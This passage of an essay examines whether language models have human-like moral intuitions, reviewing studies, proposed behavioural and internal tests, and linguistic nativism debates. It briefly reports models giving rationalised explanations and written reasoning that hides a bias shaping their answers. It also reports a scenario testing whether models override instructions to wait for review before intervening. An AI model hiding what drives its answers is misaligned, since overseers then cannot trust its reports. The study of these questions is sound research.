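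The order also changed the reasons models gave. They appealed more to duties and the equal value of lives when they reasoned before choosing, and more to good consequences, such as a doctor's benefit to society, when they explained a choice they had already made. Reasons given beforehand also better predicted how often a model saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues cautiously infer that later explanations are often rationalisations. They compared models with one another, so their result doesn't show that a particular reason produced a particular choice. But since the order also changed the choices, writing out reasons first must have affected at least some of them.

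### Answering at once

If people's intuitions are judgements they make without working anything out, an obvious place to look for a model's intuitions is the answers it gives before writing any reasoning. This is easy with many current models because users can switch written reasoning on or off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode. The models answered yes or no and named the ethical theory their answer followed, such as utilitarianism. The table shows how often the most common answer changed when reasoning was on, and how many tokens of reasoning a model used on average.

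| Model | Verdict changed | Theory changed | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Madur concludes that reasoning changes a model's account of its verdict more often than the verdict itself. Some of the difference must come from the format, since the models had six theories to choose from and only two verdicts. Many of the changes in the table could also be ordinary variation between runs. Even within one mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three choices of theory disagreed in 4 to 22.

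The two modes also differed between models. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are about two sentences, which hardly tests whether long reflection would change its answers. Gemini could not switch reasoning off completely, so its "instant" answers may have involved a little reasoning.

Reasoning had more effect where the models disagreed with one another. In the 21 scenarios that divided them when they answered without reasoning, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, rising to 6.7 with reasoning on. Madur treats this as suggestive, because the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pattern may help explain why reasoning mattered more in the driverless-car study, where the scenarios deliberately set the number of people against features such as age and status. Many of Madur's cases, by contrast, were easy or famous, and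 reasoning adds little when a model can already give the usual answer.

Like a human intuition, a model's instant answer comes without written steps. But speed doesn't distinguish an intuition from a memory, since a model that has memorised an answer gives it instantly too. Developers also train many models to reason at length, and such a model may later give immediately the kind of answer it used to reach step by step.

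This last point does not disqualify instant answers, because human intuitions may develop in a similar way. McHugh and colleagues favour the theory that moral judgement is a form of categorisation. People who repeatedly apply a rule on purpose eventually apply it automatically, so a judgement that began as reasoning can become an intuition. They can also learn a category without ever discussing why its members are wrong. On this theory, how a model came to give an instant answer matters less than what the answer now depends on.

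The larger difference is feeling, which is part of Haidt's definition. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing positive emotions in seven models made them judge acts more acceptable, while negative emotions had the opposite effect. These effects reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements and were larger in less capable models. A model could respond to emotional words in its instructions without feeling anything, even though the result resembles the influence of mood on people. The functional reading does not require feeling, but an influence that weakens as models improve may be closer to distraction than to the feeling that, according to Haidt, drives human judgement.

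Instant answers are therefore a reasonable place to look for intuitions, provided that researchers also test what the answers depend on. Madur did not compare the models with people, so his results can't show whether the models' quick verdicts vary with the facts as people's do. A closer comparison would give people and models the same new cases and collect two verdicts on each, one immediate and one after reflection, with people under time pressure for the first. If reflection changed the verdicts of people and models on the same cases and in the same direction, the models' instant answers would look much more like intuitions.

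### What people and models do

An intuition should also affect conduct. The students in the original dumbfounding study knew that juice touched by a sterile cockroach was safe, but it still put them off, and they generally refused to drink it. An opinion predictor could forecast their refusal perfectly without having any reluctance of its own.

People's conduct, however, is an imperfect guide to their moral judgements. In an experiment published in 2018 by the psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues, participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button that would shock a different mouse instead. Their answers to written trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. A model whose conduct departs from its stated judgements may therefore still resemble people. To find out, researchers have to compare the gap between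 judgement and conduct in models with the same gap in people, on the same task.

Much of the evidence on models compares one kind of answer with another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found "moral hypocrisy" in models, a gap between the abstract principles they endorse and their judgements of concrete cases. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar gap in the footbridge case, between calling the push permissible and advising it. The "choices" in the studies by Kasat, Samway and their colleagues were also answers to questions about imaginary events. They show how a model responds when asked to decide, which is closer to a stated judgement than to pressing the button.

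A test of conduct could have the model run the ventilation in a simulated hospital, with instructions to keep as many patients alive as possible and no mention of ethics. In some trials, the only way to save five patients from smoke would be to divert it into a room with one patient in it. In others, it would be to block the vent with that patient's body. A generally cautious model might hold back in both situations. If the model held back more often when the death was a means of saving the five than when it was a side effect, its conduct would be sensitive to the same distinction as people's verdicts.

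Even this test would not rule out every opinion predictor. A tuned model has learned to do what its users would approve of, so it might forecast their verdict on each option and act on the forecast. It would then avoid using the patient as a means because people object to it, much as the lodger avoids hanging out washing on a Sunday. Telling the model that the hospital's managers approve of either option would help to show whether it is only forecasting their reaction, because it would then have less reason to hold back.

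## What pattern of behaviour would show an intuition

At least three hypotheses could explain why a model's verdicts match people's. The model may be a phrase associator, which has learned which verdicts usually accompany which words. The memorising model is the crudest phrase associator, but others can judge stories they have never seen by adding up the connotations of words such as "rescue" and "steal". The model may instead be an opinion predictor, which works out what people would say and gives that as its verdict. Or it may have the intuition in the functional sense, so that its verdict depends on the facts of the case as a person's does.

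An opinion predictor and a model with the intuition could have the same sensitivity profile, but the opinion predictor's verdict also depends on what people think. If most people came to approve of the porter who blocks the vent with a patient's body, and both models learned of the change, the opinion predictor would start to approve of him too. The model with the intuition would change its forecast of what people say but could still condemn him.

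| Test | Phrase association | Opinion predictor | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | Agrees with people | Agrees with people | Agrees with people |
| Meaning-changing rewording | Often keeps the old verdict if the charged words stay | Changes as people do | Changes as people do |
| New cases in neutral language | Does little better than guessing | Agrees with people | Agrees with people |
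| Meaning-preserving rewording | Shifts with the words, even where people don't | Shifts mainly where people do | Shifts mainly where people do |
| Component effects and interactions | Match people's only if particular words mark the feature | Match people's | Match people's |
| News that opinion has changed | Reacts to the wording of the news | Forecast and verdict both change | Forecast changes, verdict mostly stays |
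| Tasks that don't ask for a verdict | Reacts only to charged words | No effect unless somebody's opinion matters to the task | Judgement affects the task, as it does for people |
| Assigned personas | Follows words that go with the persona | Takes on the persona's opinions | Can play the part, but keeps the judgement outside it |

These predictions assume that the model understands the case and can use the answer format. A real model could also mix these patterns. For example, it might rely on charged words in stories about theft but respond to the facts in stories about killing.

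### Ten new cases

Suppose a tester writes ten cases, alters each so that the human verdict changes, and publishes none of them. Assume, for illustration, that a model relying on phrase association would get an altered case right half the time, because the charged words are as likely to mislead as to help. Assume also that an opinion predictor and a model with the intuition would each get it right 90% of the time. The results could then help distinguish phrase association from the other two, but not those two from each other.

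The probability that the model gets all ten right is .5¹⁰, or about .001, on the phrase-association hypothesis and .9¹⁰, or about .35, on either of the others. Ten right answers would therefore favour each of the other hypotheses over phrase association by (.9/.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. Somebody who had thought phrase association 20 times as likely as the other two together should then think the other two together about 18 times as likely as phrase association.

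A few failures would change this a great deal. Each failure multiplies the ratio by .1/.5, or .2, while each success multiplies it by 1.8. Eight successes out of ten favour the alternatives by only about 4 to 1, and seven out of ten favour phrase association by about 2 to 1.

The difficulty of the cases matters too. If charged words give away most of the answers, phrase association might succeed 80% of the time, and then ten successes out of ten would give a ratio of only about 3. Researchers could estimate this success rate by writing a simple program that only adds up the connotations of words and counting how many of the altered cases it gets right.

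Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the ten results are independent under each hypothesis. Ten stories about smoke in a hospital, with a nurse or a cleaner in place of the porter, are closer to one case asked ten times, because a single cue that happened to give the right answer could produce all ten successes. The cases therefore need different settings and different kinds of alteration.

None of this helps separate an opinion predictor from a model with the intuition. Both had a 90% chance of getting each case right, so the likelihood ratio between them is (.9/.9)¹⁰ = 1. A thousand more such cases would leave it at 1. To tell them apart, a tester needs a situation in which they would probably behave differently.

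### Telling a judgement from a forecast

An obvious method is to ask a model "What would most people say?" and "Is it wrong?" in separate conversations. If the model accurately predicts that people will condemn a disloyal employee, but its own verdict doesn't condemn him, that verdict is not just a prediction of public opinion. It may still be a prediction of somebody else's opinion, such as that of the raters who tuned the model. Identical answers are even less informative, because anyone who shares the majority's view will give the same answer to both questions.

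A better version changes the information the model is given about people's opinions. The tester could describe an invented town where a careful survey found that nearly everybody approves of the porter's act, then ask the model what the townspeople would say and whether the act was wrong. If only the prediction changed, the verdict would not depend on opinion in the town. If both changed, the model might be predicting opinions, but it might also be deferring to others, as Eleanor did when she took her friend's word about eating meat. A sincere judge's verdict could change too, because people often treat wide agreement as evidence.

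An opinion predictor might also pass this test by ignoring the town and forecasting the opinion of its user or the public. The tester could then vary what the user seems to think, what the developer seems to want and what the public is supposed to believe. If the verdict stayed the same through all these changes, it would be hard to explain as a forecast, unless the model always forecast the opinion of the same imaginary audience, such as the typical writer of its training text. That forecast would respond to the facts of each case but not to new information about anyone's opinion, so it would function much like a judgement.

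Another approach is to look for the judgement in tasks that don't ask for one, as studies of the Knobe effect do. A tester could ask the model to shorten an incident report about the hospital to 50 words, or to write the porter a job reference. The model might leave out the reason for the sixth patient's death or mention it first, and it might write that the porter "used" the patient or that he "moved" him. Comparing reports in which the death was a means with reports in which it was a side effect would control for any general reluctance to write about death.

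But people's writing also leaks their judgements, and language models learn by predicting that writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a highly intelligent octopus. The octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. The imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances that the octopus can't observe. But a tester usually puts everything relevant to a moral case into words, so a moral imitation may never fail in this way. A model that had learned how indignant people write could write an indignant reference without being asked for its opinion.

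A model's failure to use a judgement is also ambiguous. The model may have left out the cause of death because it had only 50 words, and people don't always act on their judgements either.

Testers can also assign the model a persona, such as a retired plumber or a ruthless executive, and check whether its verdicts change. The University of Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that researchers could precisely shape the personality that a chatbot displays. Freire and colleagues mention a proposal to regard a language model as "a superposition of perspectives", with no single standpoint. An opinion predictor should change its verdicts readily with the persona, because each persona gives it a different person to predict.

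A model with the intuition might change its verdicts just as readily, though. Novelists write convincing murderers, and a model that condones murder while playing an executive may only be following instructions. Stable verdicts don't prove that a model has the intuition either, because a developer may have trained it never to speak for a ruthless character. Personas with no obvious bearing on the case make a fairer test. If making the death a means lowers a model's ratings by three points under its usual name, it should lower them by about as much when the model plays a plumber. A sensitivity that disappears when the tester gives the model a different name is hardly a disposition of the model. But an opinion predictor's ratings might also be stable here, since plumbers and other people presumably agree about the porter.

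The helpful assistant that answers when nobody has assigned a persona may be a character that the model learned to play during tuning. A tester who asks for "the model's own view" may then be asking for this character's view. If the character judges the porter consistently across all the other tests, it seems reasonable to credit the tuned model with the disposition, but we would learn little about the base model.

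The tests face different objections, so they are stronger together. Forecasting the user's opinion could explain why a verdict survives news about the town, but it poorly explains a difference between two incident reports that the user only asked the model to shorten. The best behavioural case for an intuition would be a single sensitivity profile that appeared in direct verdicts on new cases, in tasks with no moral question, and under irrelevant personas, and that persisted when the tester changed what the model believed about people's opinions.

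Researchers can't yet turn such results into a ratio like 357 to 1, because nobody knows how often a model with the intuition or an opinion predictor would pass a given trial. If the rates were 60% and 30%, ten passes would favour the intuition by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's responses in experiments, could serve as a rough control. If it passes a test easily, that test may not be able to expose an opinion predictor. The control is only rough because Centaur started as a version of Llama and may have kept whatever dispositions Llama had.

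### Why failure can mislead as well as success

A model might also fail these tests even though it has the intuition. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a performance error but still knows the past tense of "swim".

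Developmental psychologists have long had to allow for behaviour that hides what a child knows. Babies know that objects fall, but they drop their favourite toys without any sign of concern because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies a puppet show in which some objects floated with no support, the babies stared at these for longer, as if surprised.

Allowing for such limits can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so vocal anatomy was no longer a good explanation for the failure. Firestone, whose own examples mostly concern image recognition, recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which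 try to equalise the constraints on people and machines before comparing their answers.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence mostly in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model that passes a test is like a student who cheated, but seldom consider that a model that fails may be like a student who knew the answers and panicked. To avoid assuming that a model has knowledge, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide this capacity, and each could affect a moral test.

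A model may fail a test of an intuition because the task demands an unrelated skill. In an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, language models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". A base model that can't use a rating scale may likewise fail a test of the Knobe effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false-belief tests, where a base model that can't answer in the required format may still show the competence being tested in the probabilities it gives to different continuations.

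The model may also be unable to do enough processing before it answers. The fixed amount a language model does before an immediate answer is too little for some problems, which it can solve if it first writes out intermediate steps. One process may also interfere with another. In a study of small networks that learned a form of addition, answers a network had memorised earlier still spoiled its results on new sums after it had developed a general method. Interference might explain why a model gives the stock answer whenever it recognises the trolley story but responds to the facts in unfamiliar cases.

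A tester could avoid the rating scale, as Hu and Frank avoided questions about grammar. After each version of the porter's story, the tester adds "What the porter did was" and compares the probabilities of "wrong" and "fine" as the next word. If "wrong" is twice as probable as "fine" when the death is a side effect and six times as probable when it is a means, the threefold increase measures the effect of making the death a means. The model may prefer "wrong" partly because the word is more common after phrases like this one, but that preference affects both versions. The increase can't show that the model judges the act wrong, because these probabilities predict what a writer would put next. This makes it especially hard to separate an intuition from a prediction in a base model.

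Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. By contrast, in the experiment by Schröder and colleagues, only the models saw examples.

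A defender of a model could use this argument to blame every failure on the format, and then no result would count against the claim that the model has the intuition. Testers should therefore check each excuse by changing the format. If the format caused the failure, the human pattern should then appear. If it doesn't, the model is in Nim's position, and the failure becomes reasonable evidence that the model lacks the disposition.

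Ideal conditions are also harder to specify for an intuition than for arithmetic. Writing out steps helps a model show that it can add. But an intuition is a judgement made without such steps, so a long written analysis may replace the response the tester wanted to observe.

### Testing for the right considerations

In 2026 Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, explains the paper's central distinction. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. The researchers argue that existing tests establish only performance.

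The facsimile problem is that a model may produce a copy of moral reasoning without reasoning morally. Accounts of the problem differ in how much they would require of a model. Freire and colleagues describe it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Testing the model on new cases can do much to resolve that difficulty. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes the problem as the lack of any guarantee that the processes behind a model's answers are structured like the moral reasoning those answers seem to reflect. Behaviour alone can't provide that guarantee, but it is doubtful that a model needs one, since a machine that adds by an unusual but general method can still add. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike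 the human one can't be a real competence.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, designed to make an imitator fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. Adversarial questions should be new to the model, and the answer people want should be hard to guess. An example in UAB Reporter involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that only associates phrases might condemn the arrangement as incest because of the family relationships, although artificial insemination means that no relatives need have slept together.

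Haas and colleagues propose varying the details of each question to find out which considerations matter to a model. Some changes should alter the verdict and others should not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should also repeat each question in different wordings and formats. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

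The tests Haas and colleagues propose come close to measuring a sensitivity profile, but like Kilov and colleagues' test of invariance, they measure skill rather than likeness to people. An opinion predictor could also pass most of them, because people know, for example, that planning a surprise party excuses a lie and that the day of the week doesn't. Haas and colleagues add that norms vary between cultures and suggest that tests may need to be designed for particular cultures. The same applies to intuitions, because a model can only match those of a particular group of people.

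*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests a more basic requirement, that a model has settled verdicts at all. The researchers put nine leading models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review before acting. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, then ran each combination 100 times. To pass, a model's choice had to stay much the same across wordings, be reasonably predictable from run to run, and not switch back and forth as the harm increased. A model could start to intervene once a leak was serious enough, but it couldn't intervene for a small leak, ignore a larger one and intervene again for the largest. In separate versions where everyone affected preferred one option and the authorities permitted it, the model had to choose that option.

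None of the nine models met these requirements in all three jobs. In the largest shift, at one level of severity, changing only the wording moved the rate of a choice by 99 percentage points. That doesn't describe the models' usual behaviour, and nobody gave the stories to people. Still, a model that nearly always intervenes under one wording and almost never under another has no settled verdict about the leak, and such a result fits phrase association better than either alternative. Passing would show less than failing does, because an opinion predictor could meet every requirement, and so could a model with consistent values that no human shares.

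### Whether a complete match would be enough

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if a machine's behaviour matched people's in every possible test, that would not make it intelligent. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every one in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.

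The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha on any subject, including the porter. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The process need not be human. Block would call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do by quite different means, and he rules out only processes as poor as looking up a stored reply.

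The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that nobody could build such a machine. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber assumed that speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, so the number of possible conversations doubles every 0.06 seconds. Shieber let the machine store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus, but limited its signals to the speed of light. It could then converse for only about 27 seconds, or around 90 words. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would last less than six seconds. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber stresses that the argument assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics.

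Shieber's calculation doesn't refute Block's argument, which is about what is possible in principle, but it does show that a tester needn't worry about a complete table of answers. A language model can store the verdicts on published dilemmas, but no physical system could store a separate verdict for every story that somebody might write. Success on enough varied new cases is therefore strong evidence of some general method. That method could still be phrase association if the cases are easy, or opinion prediction if they are not.

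The opposing view is that a complete match in behaviour is enough to show an intuition. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, whatever its internal mechanism. Gilbert Ryle, another philosopher Block discusses, treated many mental properties as dispositions like brittleness. To call a glass brittle is just to say that it would break easily. Somebody who takes this view of intuitions would say that a model has one if, in every possible situation, it would judge, write and act as a person with the intuition would. They would reject the objection that such a model was "only predicting", because they think having an intuition just is being disposed to behave in these ways.

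On the dispositional view, if an opinion predictor differs from a system with moral intuitions in any way worth arguing about, there is some situation in which it would behave differently, and testers can look for it. This is attractive, but the view has a weakness. It has to credit Block's machine with Aunt Bertha's intuitions, even though nothing in the machine assesses the porter's act. The functional reading of intuition avoids this result if it adds the modest condition that the system reaches its verdict from the features of the case by a method that extends to new cases. Millière and Rathkopf make the same distinction for arithmetic. They count a general method as a competence even if no human uses it, but not a giant table of memorised sums.

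Others will object that behaviour is the wrong evidence, because an intuition is a conscious event in which something seems true. Block's distinction between pain and intelligence helps to explain the disagreement. We can easily imagine an actor who pretends perfectly to be in pain and feels none. It is much harder to imagine somebody unintelligent who pretends perfectly to be intelligent, which is why Block needed such an exotic machine for his example. If a moral intuition is like pain, no behaviour will ever prove that a model has one, but if it is more like intelligence, sufficiently varied and flexible behaviour comes close to proof.

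Both comparisons are partly right, since human intuitions involve both an experience and a skill in responding to cases. People can't observe one another's experiences either, but each person knows that they have intuitions and that others have similar brains. This supports inferring a conscious seeming from another person's verdict, but not from a language model's. On the experiential view, then, behaviour can show at most that a model has the skill. That would still be a substantial finding, because neither associating phrases nor predicting opinions amounts to that skill.

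### What internal evidence could add

Researchers can also study a language model's internal workings, which might help them choose between hypotheses that fit its behaviour equally well. The model's written reasoning is not a substitute for this. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites an experiment in which researchers biased models' answers, and the models' reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the bias.

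Freire and colleagues describe a more direct method in a study of the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the model's moves changed. A similar experiment could look for a pattern of activations that represents whether a death is a means of saving others. If altering that pattern changed the verdict on the porter while the story's wording stayed the same, phrase association would be a much less plausible explanation.

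To distinguish a judgement from a forecast, researchers could look inside the model for one pattern that represents what people would say and another that goes with the model's own verdict, then alter each in turn. If changing the forecast always changed the verdict, but changing the verdict did not change the forecast, the model would seem to be predicting opinion. The opposite result would suggest that it judges the case first and uses its judgement to guess what others think, as people often do. If altering either one left the other unchanged, the verdict would not depend on the forecast. A single shared pattern would be the hardest result to interpret, because it would fit both hypotheses.

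Freire and colleagues and Millière and Rathkopf both warn that researchers can often read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Finding a pattern labelled "means" is therefore weak evidence until somebody alters the pattern to test whether the model uses it. Altering it may also disrupt more than intended, as activation patching seems to have done in the study of the Knobe effect. Researchers also choose the labels, and they may see a human concept in a pattern that only roughly corresponds to it.

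Linguists have a similar dispute about grammar. Some dismiss language models as records of how people use language, with no bearing on the competence behind it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this dismissal may be premature, because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal workings. Researchers can use both methods to study moral judgement too.

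Internal evidence might show that the three hypotheses are too simple. In the study of addition, a single network contained both a general method and a set of memorised answers, and the memorised answers faded only later in training. A language model could likewise have a stock response to the footbridge case, a way of predicting public opinion when asked about it, and a sensitivity to whether harm is used as a means. The wording of a question could then determine which of these produces the verdict.

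## What the argument about the origins of intuitions needs

Suppose that a model passed every behavioural test for the intuition against killing one person as a means of saving others, and that the internal evidence agreed. An advocate of the natural-experiment argument would say that this intuition can come from culture alone, because the model learned from human text and began with no evolved moral sense. That could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence:

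- Recovery: human text contains enough information for a learner to work out what verdicts people give.
- Learnability: a learner with no innate moral content can acquire the intuition itself from text.
- Development: people do acquire the intuition from their culture in this way.

A model that matches people's verdicts on unseen cases supports recovery. The cases have to be unseen because a model could match published ratings by repeating them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports some evidence that models do more than repeat. The researchers searched the training text of a model called OLMo for material related to its moral answers and found little direct copying, although the related passages differed considerably from one language to another. Recovery doesn't depend on how the model reaches its verdicts, so an opinion predictor would be enough.

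A model can show that a moral intuition is learnable only if its verdicts are sensitive to the same features of cases as people's verdicts, and to a similar degree. A model might match human verdicts in most new cases because it responds strongly to whether a death was avoidable, yet ignore whether the death was a means to an end. It would then have recovered many verdicts without acquiring the intuition about killing as a means. Even matching sensitivities may not be quite enough, since a model that only predicts people's opinions could have them too.

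To support a claim about development, the argument also needs learning conditions like those of a child. A visitor who learns a town's streets from a map shows that they can be learned that way, not that the residents learned them that way.

### How linguists argue from machines to children

Linguists have argued for decades about a similar inference, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is the best-known case for innate grammar. *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2022) defines the argument as applying when people systematically reach conclusions about their language that the evidence they heard doesn't justify. Something innate must then make up the difference. The argument's weak point has always been that nobody could say exactly what the evidence justified. Neural networks seem to offer a way to find out, because researchers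 can give a network the evidence and see what it learns.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two nativist claims that people sometimes confuse. The stronger claim is that no amount of exposure to language could teach grammar to a learner with no built-in grammatical knowledge. The weaker claim is that the language children actually hear is not enough to do so. Language models write grammatical sentences after training on text, which counts strongly against the stronger claim and so supports learnability, in the terms used above. But they were trained on far more language than any child hears, so they don't directly contradict the weaker claim or support a conclusion about development.

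Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman (2022) state the conditions more exactly in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*. They call anything that makes successful learning more likely an advantage, whether an innate bias or a kind of experience. To find out whether an advantage is necessary, researchers remove it and see whether the learner still succeeds. One of their examples is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", in which the last verb sits inside three layers of clauses. Researchers could remove all such sentences from the training text, then test whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live". If it does, the model didn't need to see them.

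The result extends to people only if the model also has no other substantial advantage over them. If the model succeeds, its disadvantages don't weaken the argument. If a program that can't see, hear or talk to anybody learns a rule, then a child who can do all three should be able to learn it too. Gabe Dupre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that extra information helps only a learner who can use it, and that a child surrounded by sights and sounds has more possibilities to sort through.

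Even a result that met all these conditions would have a limited meaning because, as Warstadt and Bowman point out, showing that a bias is unnecessary doesn't show that people lack it. Someone born with useful knowledge has a head start over someone who must acquire it, so evolution may build in something that people could have learned.

Researchers could use the same method to study the intuition about means. They would remove all discussion of trolley problems from the training text, along with every passage that explains why it is wrong to use people, then train a model from scratch and test it on new cases. If its verdicts still depended on whether a death was a means, it must have picked up this sensitivity from ordinary writing, perhaps from the leaked judgements that Heyes describes.

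Ordinary language models don't meet the condition about unfair advantages. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child has heard at most about 100 million words by puberty. GPT-3 trained on about 200 billion words, which they equate to 20,000 years of human experience. Recent models have trained on far more text.

The amount of training text can change how well a model learns grammar. In a test of 12 areas of English grammar, a model trained on 30 billion words came within two percentage points of human accuracy, or beat it, in six. Models trained on 100 million words did so in at most two. Later work has been more favourable to learning from less text. Millière lists ten studies of models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, and nine of them at least moderately support the view that the grammar in question can be learned. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in *The successes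 and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, objects that even these models' training environments and learning resources are a poor match for a child's.

Counting words is a worse guide to moral learning than to grammar. A child also learns about right and wrong from scoldings, quarrels over toys and other people's faces, none of which is available to a text-only model. The model has the advantage of being trained on moral philosophy and thousands of published verdicts. Some moral expectations also appear very early. In a 2017 experiment that Fu cites, 17-month-olds expected members of a group to support one another. An expectation that appears before a child can follow a story is unlikely to have come from anything much like text, though the child could have learned it in some other way.

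The argument is stronger for morality than for grammar in one respect, because the premise that models begin without a moral sense is safer than the corresponding premise about grammar. Dupre warns that a network may have a hidden bias towards human grammar, because engineers designed the usual architecture to find links between words that are far apart in a sentence. It is hard to see how that design could favour one view of killing over another.

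### What speakers say and what they know

A model could satisfy Warstadt and Bowman's conditions without learning what speakers know. Dupre argues that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are about what speakers know, and only indirectly about what they say. If a model sorts good sentences from bad ones by rules that no speaker uses, its success is evidence that the sorting is learnable, but not that anyone could learn the speakers' rules from the same evidence.

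Dupre also doubts that models trained on text will learn those rules. People's writing reflects their grammar, but also their beliefs, purposes and audience. Training pushes a model towards a compact way of capturing the whole mixture, and the best one need not contain the grammar as a separate part. Moral writing is at least as mixed. A printed verdict on the porter might reflect the writer's intuition, but it might also reflect the law, a religious teaching, good manners or a wish to look compassionate.

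The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi takes the opposite view. In a passage Millière quotes, he says that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" that generative linguists have made. As Dupre explains it, Piantadosi thinks we should judge a theory by its predictions, and that we should treat language models as our best theory of language because they make remarkably few grammatical errors. If the models don't contain the rules that linguists attribute to speakers, he thinks we have reason to doubt that speakers have those rules.

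Someone could say the same about morality. On this view, if a model predicted people's moral judgements better than any theory did, we would have to revise our idea of an intuition to fit the model, and it would make little sense to ask whether the model had "really" acquired one.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to Piantadosi, objects that a theory must explain as well as predict. It compares what language models reveal about human language to what aeroplanes reveal about how birds fly. It also argues that we can't tell whether a model has human abilities without a separate account of what those abilities are. The moral evidence supports this last point. GPT-4o-mini predicted people's ratings almost perfectly on published scenarios but poorly on altered ones, and researchers needed some idea of what people were responding to in order to know which alterations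 to try.

Dupre's doubt is also vulnerable because, as Millière notes, it applies only if what speakers know differs greatly from how they use language, and many linguists deny this. In ethics, the force of the doubt depends largely on what an intuition is. If it is the product of unconscious rules that are hard to infer from verdicts, even many matching verdicts may show little. On the functional reading, an intuition is a disposition to judge, which the sensitivity profile describes fairly directly. Dupre's distinction would still rule out agreement on familiar cases as evidence of learnability, but a matching profile on new cases would be much harder to dismiss.

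### Disagreement about moral competence

Linguists have a reasonably clear idea of what they need to explain. Native speakers mostly agree that "every child have studied" is wrong, and nobody had to teach them this. Moral psychologists and philosophers, however, disagree about what someone competent at moral judgment has learned, or whether that competence is learned at all.

John Mikhail, one of the theorists Fu criticises, treats moral judgement much as Noam Chomsky treats grammar. People distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, although hardly anyone teaches children to do so. Mikhail infers that an innate moral faculty supplies the rules. A counterexample to this account would have to be a learner that lacks the faculty but acquires the same rules from experience.

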